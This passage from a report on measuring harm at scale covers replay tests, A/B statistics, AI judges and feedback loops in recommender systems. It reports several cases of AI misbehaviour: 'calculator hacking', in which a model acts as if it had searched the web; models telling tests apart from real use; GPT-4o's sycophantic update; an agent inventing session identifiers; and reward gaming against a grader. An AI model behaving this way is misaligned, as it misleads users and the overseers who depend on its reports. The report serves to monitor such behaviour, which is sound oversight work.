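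The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

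Replay has another advantage over conventional tests, which models can often recognise and may therefore treat differently from real use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real traffic, the model labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

OpenAI says replay can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times a day. Replay also regenerates only one answer per conversation. The team saw no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns, but its graders judged only the final answer, so they could easily miss a model that slowly draws someone into a delusion.

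OpenAI has since used replay on its coding agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

### How many users an A/B test needs

A standard approximation gives the number of users needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16 × variance ÷ effect²

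The effect is the smallest difference the operator wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. These values give a 5% chance of a false alarm if the change does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is *p* × (1 − *p*). If a harm affects 0.07% of users and the operator wants to detect a 10% relative rise, to 0.077%, the calculation is:

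*n* ≈ 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 ÷ 0.00007² ≈ 2.3 million

Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many users, because the formula squares the effect.

With 100,000 users per group, the operator would expect 70 cases among users of the old version and 77 among users of the new one. Chance often produces a gap of seven, so the test would detect the rise only about 9% of the time. It could reliably detect only a rise of about 50% or more. A small test that finds "no significant increase" in a rare harm is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

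A service with a billion users has enough people for test groups of 2.3 million. But if the change raises the rate of harm by 10%, about 160 more people in the test group will suffer it, which is a good reason to try replay first.

The formula also assumes that the operator knows which users came to harm. The operator might instead rely on the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The false alarms would then add so much noise that the test would need about 43 million users per group. If reviewers checked everyone flagged, the test would need about 2.5 million users per group, but the reviewers would have to check around 27,000 people in each group.

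### Guardrails and early looks

A team that wants to increase viewing time will judge its change mainly by viewing time. *Guardrail metrics* are measures that the change must not worsen, however much it improves the main one. Examples are how often people report videos and how many views go to videos that break the rules.

An operator should set the largest acceptable rise in a guardrail metric in advance and require evidence that the true rise is smaller. If it blocks a change only when the metric gets significantly worse, harmful changes are more likely to pass in smaller tests. For example, suppose an operator accepts a rise of up to 10% and runs a test with a million users per group, which finds 700 cases in the control group and 720 in the test group. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about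 13%. The operator hasn't shown that the rise is below 10%, so it should extend the test.

Even strict guardrails let small harms accumulate. Suppose an operator releases 100 changes in a year, and each increases the rate of a harm by a relative 0.5%. If the harm initially affects 0.07% of users, detecting one such increase would take more than 900 million users per group. Together, the 100 changes would increase the rate by 65%. The operator could probably detect that increase by comparing a holdout of about 70,000 users who received none of the changes with an equal number who received them all.

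#### Checking results before the test ends

Operators need to check guardrail metrics every day, because they can't leave people in a harmful test for three weeks. But an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If an operator looks ten times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

*Always-valid tests* solve this problem. One version works like a bet. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 when a new case of harm comes from the test group, and by 0.8 when one comes from the control group. If the groups are the same size and the change makes no difference, each new case is equally likely to come from either group, so the odds are fair. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the operator looks.

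After 100 cases, 60 of them in the test group, the stake is about 7.5. That split would already be significant in an ordinary test. If the pattern continues, the stake passes 20 at around 150 cases, and the operator stops the test. The operator waits for those 50 extra cases in exchange for being able to check the results at any time. The multipliers used here suit a harm that has risen by half. If the true rise were only 10%, the stake would tend to shrink. An operator can deal with this by placing several bets of different sizes and averaging the stakes.

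### When the two groups affect each other

The control group is supposed to show what would have happened without the change. If the change affects the control group too, a problem known as *interference*, the comparison is misleading. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes two ways this happens in recommender systems. The old and new versions of the system may train on the same pool of data, or they may use the same features, such as a count of how often people have watched a video.

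Suppose a new version of a feed shows more videos about fake cancer cures. Test users watch them, and both versions learn from the shared training data that the videos are popular. The videos' share of views rises from 0.07% to 0.09% in the test group and to 0.08% in the control group. The A/B test shows a difference of 0.01 percentage points, although the share in the test group has risen by 0.02. Comparing each group with its own earlier figures would help to reveal the full increase.

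*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a large live system that promoted recently published items in some countries but not others. In countries without the change, people whose tastes overlapped more with those of people in the test countries viewed more of the recent items. This suggests that the change also affected people outside the test, though the researchers acknowledge that the correlation isn't rigorous proof.

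Sharing data between the two versions in an A/B test can even make the worse one win. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for a simplified model of recommendation. An algorithm that always picks whatever has done best so far may settle on a mediocre item and never find a better one. In a test with shared data, it learns about better items from the other algorithm's experiments, without having to show its own users the poor ones. It performs well in the test, but when the operator releases it to everyone, those experiments stop and it can get stuck. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether results across all users get worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic. If they do, the worse version may have won the test.

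#### The cost of separating the groups

An operator can prevent much of this interference by separating the groups, so that test users see only items from creators in the test group and control users see only items from other creators. The interference can be serious enough to justify the separation. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work at LinkedIn in which interference distorted results by up to 230% of the effect.

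But separating users into groups also changes what they see. In a test at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, Shen and colleagues left the recommendation software unchanged and varied only how many creators each group could see. Cutting the share of creators from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for new content from unfamiliar accounts by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of creators and viewers, it fell by 29.8%. Viewing time across the whole feed fell by about a tenth as much.

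Separation also causes a problem for safety tests, because a few accounts may be responsible for most of a harm. If 20 accounts produce most of the fraud on a service, a group with a random 2% of creators has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them.

Some effects of a change appear only after every user has it. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new format for thumbnails (preview pictures) at the gaming platform Roblox. Tests before the launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement, possibly because creators had redesigned their pictures to suit the format. The paper gives no effect sizes, and something else may have changed in the meantime. Harm could still plausibly grow in the same way. For example, spammers have much more reason to adapt to a ranking rule when it covers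 all users than when it covers 1% of them.

### When short tests give the wrong answer

Facebook once kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of the rules that demote low-quality posts. The rules that mattered most targeted clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active. If Facebook had looked only at the first month, it might have concluded that the rules hurt its business.

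Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases in which the early effect of a change later reversed. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often.

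Most experts at the workshop thought that such reversals were rare, and that they are overrepresented in published work because they make interesting papers. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring for ordinary product changes, but much less so for safety, because many safety measures change how a system judges the quality of content. This is one of three areas where the experts said reversals are more common. Teams also tend to stop tests early when the results look very bad, so there is little long-term evidence about those changes.

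Short tests can also get the direction of an effect right but underestimate its size. According to the workshop, a change to a social media feed takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a one-week test captures about 15% of it. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

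Almost all of this evidence concerns activity and revenue. A holdout shows an effect on debt or mental health only if the operator measures those things, for example with surveys. Holdouts from safety measures also leave some people less protected. That may be acceptable for clickbait, but it would be very hard to defend for material that encourages suicide.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in both offline and A/B tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

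GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI often tests small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one updated model. In this case, the changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

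A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times, reports that engineers chose a handful of candidate versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tested them on some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day, which had become an important measure of success at the company.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said that it felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning and released the model because users liked it.

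The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more worrying behaviour, including answers that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

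The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to the investigation, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

#### What the A/B test measured

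OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in the tests. Good results were therefore poor evidence that the training had worked as intended.

A larger test would not have helped, because OpenAI's release process did not measure sycophancy, even though its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Grading a few hundred answers from each version would have been enough to reveal a rise in flattering answers from 5% to 10% of the total. With a guardrail metric for flattery, the testers could have weighed any increase against the favourable ratings.

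OpenAI's flattering update is a strong example for critics of user approval as a safety signal. Flattery is pleasant in a single answer, but someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may not discover otherwise until they have spent their savings. OpenAI argues that its tests can't anticipate every problem and that real-world use helps to reveal the ones they miss. Users did recognise the problem within two days, after offline tests had missed it, but they did so through public complaints after the full release. The A/B test's own measures had favoured the update.

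Live tests are worth running because they produce real conversations, which no offline test contains. When judging safety, users' approval of those conversations should count for very little, but their disapproval is more useful. OpenAI acknowledges that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It has also described using language models to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to check whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused this. OpenAI says it uses mood only to guide the search and does not train models to improve users' mood.

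#### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI quickly kept its promise about sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This kind of measurement was missing in April. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training.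 If the same grader produced both the reward and the reported scores, part of the improvement may reflect the model learning to score well with that grader.

There is some evidence of better communication too. OpenAI disclosed that one version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on offline mental health tests than the previous month's version, and it later published safety scores for the May and June 2026 updates to GPT-5.5 Instant.

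There is much less public evidence about the most important promise, which is to hold back a model that users like when testers object to its behaviour. OpenAI did introduce alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, but it introduced them after a security incident and because of the model's hacking abilities. That is very different from delaying a popular chatbot because it is too agreeable.

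The commercial pressure that favoured HH remains. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

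## Using AI models to review sessions

Anyone who read a few of GPT-4o's flattering answers could see the problem, but a service with a billion users produces far more sessions than people can read. Operators now review some sessions with an *AI judge*, a language model that grades the outputs or sessions of another system.

The operator first samples sessions, each a single visit to a feed or conversation with an assistant. A language model, the judge, scores every session against written criteria and usually gives a reason. Software, often another language model, then groups the low-scoring sessions by likely cause, and people review the groups and decide what to do. A judge can mark a horror film on a child's profile as a bad recommendation even if the child watched it, whereas a click rate would count it as a success.

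### Product recommendations at Target

The four-hourly checks mentioned earlier, which *MOSS* described in October 2026, are a loop of this kind. The American retailer Target has run it for more than six months. In each run, the software picks a set of products, favouring popular ones, and collects the site's recommendations for each. The judge, OpenAI's o3, receives only the product titles and a description of the purpose, which may be to show related items, items bought together, or substitutes. It scores each recommendation from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or less raises an alert, and low scores also trigger a second prompt to identify the cause, such as a wrong category or bad data.

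To test the judge, two experts labelled 498 pairs of products without seeing any AI scores. They agreed on 85% of the pairs, but because most recommendations are fine, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the experts achieved, was 0.49, which statisticians usually call moderate. A third expert settled the roughly 73 pairs on which the two disagreed, nearly as many as the 87 recommendations finally labelled bad. The judge agreed with each expert about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy because the experts' own agreement was only moderate.

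*MOSS* summarises accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The results cover about 420 of the pairs, because Target's older measure of product similarity could not score the rest.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3, original prompt | 57.4% | 75.3% | 0.652 |
| o3, deployed prompt | 52.9% | 58.4% | 0.556 |
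| Older similarity measure | 45.8% | 63.6% | 0.533 |

Target deployed the weaker prompt because software could read its replies more reliably and because it flagged 20.3% of pairs instead of 24.1%, few enough for the staff to handle. The prompt cut the false-positive rate for related items, the largest group, from 16.3% to 9.8%. It also cut recall for substitutes from 63% to 32%. A shop can tolerate some poor substitutes, but a safety team that chose its prompt this way would miss harm because it had too few reviewers. Target plans to try a different prompt for each type of recommendation, which might avoid the trade-off.

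The loop has led engineers to two confirmed defects. The first, the incident already mentioned, was an error in the statistics behind recommendations based on other customers' behaviour. It affected less popular products in a few categories, which made up too small a share of traffic to change the overall click rate much. The second was in the software that fills empty places in a list of products to buy together. It had put an adult horror paperback and an adult romance novel next to a board book for small children, and the judge scored both 1 out of 10.

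Target then tested the old and new versions of that list offline, without customers, for 99 products. The share of recommendations that raised an alert fell from 41.6% to 9.8%. The same judge that had found the fault also scored the fix. The new version made only 348 recommendations, compared with 995 before, so some of the improvement may come from leaving places in the list empty.

### Viewing sessions at Disney

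Disney's AURA, which Kim and colleagues described in September 2026, reads whole viewing sessions on two streaming services. A judge marks each session good or bad. To find sessions for closer study, the system runs database searches that engineers wrote for known problems, such as unsuitable titles on children's profiles. Several AI agents also examine the data independently and suggest groups of sessions that look wrong. The system merges the agents' suggestions and ranks them by votes. More agents then read the sessions in batches and sort the failures into categories. For each major category, an agent studies a sample and suggests a cause.

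The AI judge marked 19.5% of sessions as bad on a family-oriented service (18,901 of 96,801) and 4.1% on a service for general audiences (4,154 of 101,594). These rates can't be compared directly, because Disney wrote and calibrated the judge's instructions separately for each service and revised one set partway through.

On both services, nearly half of the bad sessions involved the wrong genre. Suggestions unsuitable for the viewer's age appeared in 533 bad sessions on the family service and 76 on the other. AURA rated these age-related problems as medium and low severity because it bases severity on how common a failure is. A rule that kept only categories with at least 5% of bad sessions would have dropped both groups. AURA makes an exception for safety problems and keeps them however rare they are. Any system that ranks findings by frequency needs the same exception.

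In an early run, one of the agents also included 904 made-up session identifiers in its findings, attached to the names of real collections, which made them look plausible. Software now deletes any identifier that does not appear in the input and checks that the files named in a proposed code change exist. The agents can read production data but not alter it, and they write code in a separate copy of the software. An engineer reviews each proposal, and a named person is responsible for every change that goes live. This caution seems justified, because AURA proposed two plausible fixes for the genre problem and neither improved the ranking of the affected sessions in offline tests.

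### The cost of judging every session

Disney paid $321 to judge the 96,801 sessions on the family service, or about a third of a cent per session. AURA's later analysis added $28. At the same price per session, judging one session a day for each of a billion users would cost about $3.3 million a day, or about $1.2 billion a year. The largest companies could afford that.

Sampling remains common because it is often good enough. The sample of 548,000 from the earlier section on prevalence, which is large enough to estimate a rate of 0.07% to within a tenth of its value, would cost about $1,800 to judge. Reviewing every session is more useful for finding the particular people affected, or a fault in a very small subset.

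An operator can also run a cheap judge on everything and a better one on a sample. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) prices two such judges at $0.000195 and $0.00156 per item. For a billion items, the cheap judge would cost $195,000 and using the better one on a random tenth would add $156,000, compared with $1.56 million for using the better one on everything. In Li's tests, a mild fault confined to one topic never showed up in a combined figure for all topics, whatever the sampling rate, but it did show up when each topic was tracked separately.

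The price of AI review may fall much further. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two models that return only the probability of each permitted answer. Ordinary AI judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each of the two models was significantly less accurate than they were in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. One of the two models judged 5,003 criteria for 6.3 cents, or about $12,600 per billion verdicts. The texts were short, so a long session would cost more.

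Netflix saves money by judging items instead of sessions. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with short AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title. Many viewers can share one explanation, so AI judges could check all of them, hundreds of thousands a week, before anyone saw them. Writing and judging the explanations cost a few thousand dollars a week in total. If an explanation failed, the model that wrote it received the judge's reason and tried again, up to three times. The system dropped explanations that still failed.

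Human reviewers' time is often a tighter limit than computing costs. Even at the lower of Disney's two rates, a billion sessions would include 41 million bad ones. If a judge with the error rates of Target's deployed version looked for a harm present in 0.07% of sessions, fewer than one in 280 alerts would be correct.

### Grouping private conversations

Staff who read people's conversations with an assistant can learn about their illnesses, debts and affairs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without showing staff the text. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still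 contains private information. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, the system sorted 94% into the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would cost less than $500,000.

Grouping conversations can reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. Clio found requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was within the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. For safety work of this kind, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, which it keeps for research, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

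In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio and AI judges to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, a stronger one graded the rest, and Clio grouped descriptions of the worrying ones. In 0.076% of conversations, the judge found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. More than 95% of the judge's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this is a lenient test because one level can separate moderate from severe.

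In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. As with OpenAI's flattering update, an operator relying on ratings would have counted them as successes.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only totals and group descriptions. Nobody could read the underlying conversations, so mistakes caused by a badly worded question were hard to catch. The teams practised on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use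 Claude”* (2026) adds that the company withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected a faulty prompt.

It is unclear how well these systems protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted. Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from the data it released in August 2026, and they failed. The company considers attacks like CLIOPATRA impractical on the real service, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that its audit assumed too weak an attacker. *Urania* (2025) offers an alternative with a formal privacy guarantee based on differential privacy, the noise-adding technique Meta used for its advertising figures.

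### Judges that make the same mistakes

Disney checked AURA's judge by asking three other AI models to review about 200 of its verdicts on each of two services. A majority of the three agreed with 96% of the verdicts on the family service and 88% on the other. Kim and colleagues treat this as a calibration check and leave a human audit for future work. Such agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct, because the models may share the judge's mistakes.

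Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept something false. Applied to judges that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful sessions, with a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, it becomes:

both miss = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂))

If two judges each miss 20% of the sessions they should flag, and their errors are independent, 4% of those sessions will be missed by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 8.8%.

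Choosing a judge from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple factual claims, inferring their verdicts from signals inside the models. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the signals, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so better judges may not solve the problem.

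Adding more judges brings little benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product labels were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when one of their cheap models was most confidently wrong, ordinary AI judges repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

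Suppose an assistant gives warm, fluent reassurance to a frightened user who needs a doctor. If AI judges tend to reward that tone, every judge on a panel may approve the answer. To find such errors, the operator needs people to label a random sample of sessions that includes ones the judges passed.

### When the judge changes

Updating a judge model can change its scores even when the system it monitors stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three open models. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed. The new version still wrote a specific, plausible reason for each score, so someone reading a few of its reports might not have noticed. The updated Qwen model gave higher scores on average, which on a dashboard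 would look like an improvement in the system under review.

A model's accuracy is just as sensitive to its prompt. When Target's engineers gave o3's deployed prompt to GPT-5, the chance that GPT-5 would score a random bad recommendation below a random good one fell from about 84% to 53%, barely better than guessing.

Target compares each run's scores with the previous week's, and the previous week's with the previous month's. These comparisons can detect a change, but they don't show whether the judge or the recommender caused it. To distinguish the two, Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled examples and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since the examples never change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method uses a betting test like the one described earlier for A/B tests. It identified a change of model version in all 60 trial runs,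 and correctly attributed the shift to a stricter prompt in 110 of 120. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on recent data gave false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Fixed examples become less representative as the service changes. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because users bring it new kinds of cases. Netflix therefore had at least three people rate each of about 300 new explanations every week of its experiment. An alert would go off if the judge did worse than the average rater by more than two standard deviations of the raters' own scores, but this did not happen in five weeks.

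The permitted gap widens when raters disagree, so difficult samples don't cause needless alerts. But the judge can also become much less accurate on the cases people find hardest to assess, and no alert will follow. For safety criteria, it would make sense to add a fixed minimum for the share of serious failures that the judge catches.

### Harms missing from the criteria

Netflix's raters found problems even though the judge passed every weekly check. Some explanations met all the required criteria but were still confusing or oddly framed. Others compared stand-up comedians who had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. Agreement between people and the judge could not have revealed these faults, because both applied criteria that didn't mention them. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines that the raters and judges follow.

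Disney's experience shows why operators still prefer fixed criteria. When AURA's agents could invent categories, they produced more than 30 overlapping ones for the general-audience service. A closed list of 13 made the results much more consistent, but the agents may file an unfamiliar kind of harm under the nearest existing heading. About 42% of that service's bad sessions were not in any category in the final findings, either because their category was too small or because the session gave too little to diagnose. A new harm would probably first appear among these sessions, so people should read some of them.

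Anthropic warns researchers that if they ask Claude an open-ended question, such as what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something, however trivial. Claude also tends to exaggerate, and can describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, and using fixed categories to estimate how common a behaviour is, rather than the size of a group of similar conversations. Clio-style grouping can suggest a new criterion, which a judge can then apply to a random sample. Grouping works only for patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would not find a single case of extreme misuse.

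Privacy rules also limit what an AI judge can review. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so if a delusion had grown slightly in each of fifty mild chats, their judge would have graded each chat separately and missed the overall growth.

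## Harm that builds up over many recommendations

Reviewing recommendations one at a time can miss harm that builds up, just as a judge that reads one conversation at a time can. In the earlier example of weight-loss videos shown to a girl recovering from an eating disorder, reviewers would rightly approve every video, because the harm comes from the repetition. To find this harm, an operator has to measure each user's cumulative exposure as well as check single items.

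*Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, this content made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Instagram's rules allowed it. Meta's screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the content that the researchers considered sensitive. The researchers could not establish whether the posts made teenagers feel worse or whether those who already felt bad looked at more of them.

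### A simple feedback loop

Suppose a theme such as dieting starts at 2% of a user's feed. Its odds are its share divided by the share of everything else, or 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204. The user watches these videos a little longer than others, and each time she refreshes the feed, the system multiplies the theme's odds by 1.2:

odds after *n* refreshes = 0.0204 × 1.2ⁿ

share of the feed = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

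| Refreshes | Theme's share of her feed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 11.2% |
| 15 | 23.9% |
| 20 | 43.9% |
| 22 | 53.0% |
| 30 | 82.9% |

The theme takes up more than half the feed after 22 refreshes, although no single refresh raises its share by as much as five percentage points. On a service with a billion users, if this loop affects one user in a thousand, that is a million people. If the theme stays at 2% of everyone else's feed, its share of all views rises by only about 0.05 points, to 2.05%. Ordinary news, such as a celebrity's new diet, could cause a change that large in an afternoon.

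Reviewing a random sample of views would not help much. A sample of 10,000 would include about 205 views on the theme, only five of them from the affected users, and reviewers would correctly label all 205 as permitted.

The model leaves out most of what happens in a real feed. It has only one theme, and every refresh raises that theme's odds by the same factor. Real users get bored, other interests compete for space, and many operators limit repetition. Chance matters too, since one gripping early video can start a loop. The model also doesn't distinguish harmful themes from harmless ones, so a feed that is half gardening would follow the same curve.

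Recovery depends on how strongly the system responds when the user loses interest. If she starts skipping the theme after 22 refreshes and the factor drops to 0.8, the theme's share falls back to 2% after another 18 refreshes. If the system gives skipping so little weight that the factor drops only to 0.98, recovery takes about 200 refreshes.

All the growth in this model comes from the system's response to what she watches, but her tastes may change as well. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates the two processes mathematically. In its simulations, showing some randomly chosen items and continually adding new ones to the pool slowed the narrowing. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates systems that train on behaviour they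 have already influenced. Users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off. Both results depend on assumptions about how people react, so they show that such loops can occur but not how often they do.

### Measuring what each user has seen

The basic measure is a user's *theme share*, the fraction of their last *N* items that are on a given theme. When *N* is small, the measure responds quickly to changes but is noisy. If the true share of dieting items in someone's feed is 10%, and each item is an independent draw, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points when *N* is 50 and less than 3 when *N* is 500.

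An AI model can label each video once, and the operator can reuse the label for every viewer. The cost then depends on the number of videos rather than the number of views. The operator doesn't need to store long histories either, because it can update one figure for each user and theme after every item:

new figure = 0.99 × old figure + 0.01 × (1 if the item is on the theme, otherwise 0)

This figure is roughly an average over the last hundred items, with recent items counting most. Even without the full history, a list of people with high figures for eating disorders or self-harm is sensitive health information, so the operator would have to protect it.

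Averaging theme share over all users would give the overall share, so the operator has to look at the *upper tail*, the figures for the most exposed people. The 99th percentile would miss the loop in the example, because only 0.1% of users are in it. A count of users whose theme share exceeds 30% would rise from almost none to about a million.

Whether a feed reaches the threshold depends heavily on how the operator defines a theme. If loneliness, break-ups and self-hatred count as separate themes and each makes up 15% of someone's feed, none reaches the threshold, although nearly half the feed is bleak. A high share also doesn't prove harm. A dietitian's feed may be full of dieting videos because she wants them, so the operator also needs surveys or other evidence of how the most exposed users are doing.

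*Fade time* is the number of items the system shows after a user stops engaging with a theme and before the theme's share of recommendations falls below a set level. Some users will leave the app before then. The operator should count them separately, because excluding them would make fade times look shorter than they are.

The last measure is how a user's feed changes after they press "not interested", the button for rejecting a video. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because people press the button when a theme is unusually prominent, and the theme might have faded anyway. The comparison therefore needs a control group of similar users who did not press it.

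Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's feedback controls with 22,722 volunteers. Some had a button that sent YouTube a rejection, and the control group had one that sent nothing. "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

### Evidence from YouTube

Much of the early research on rabbit holes, in which a feed draws someone into ever narrower or more extreme content, concerned politics on YouTube. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They found that recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts watched more, but a growing share came from channels they classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. That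 share never exceeded 2.5%, though more than 36% of accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

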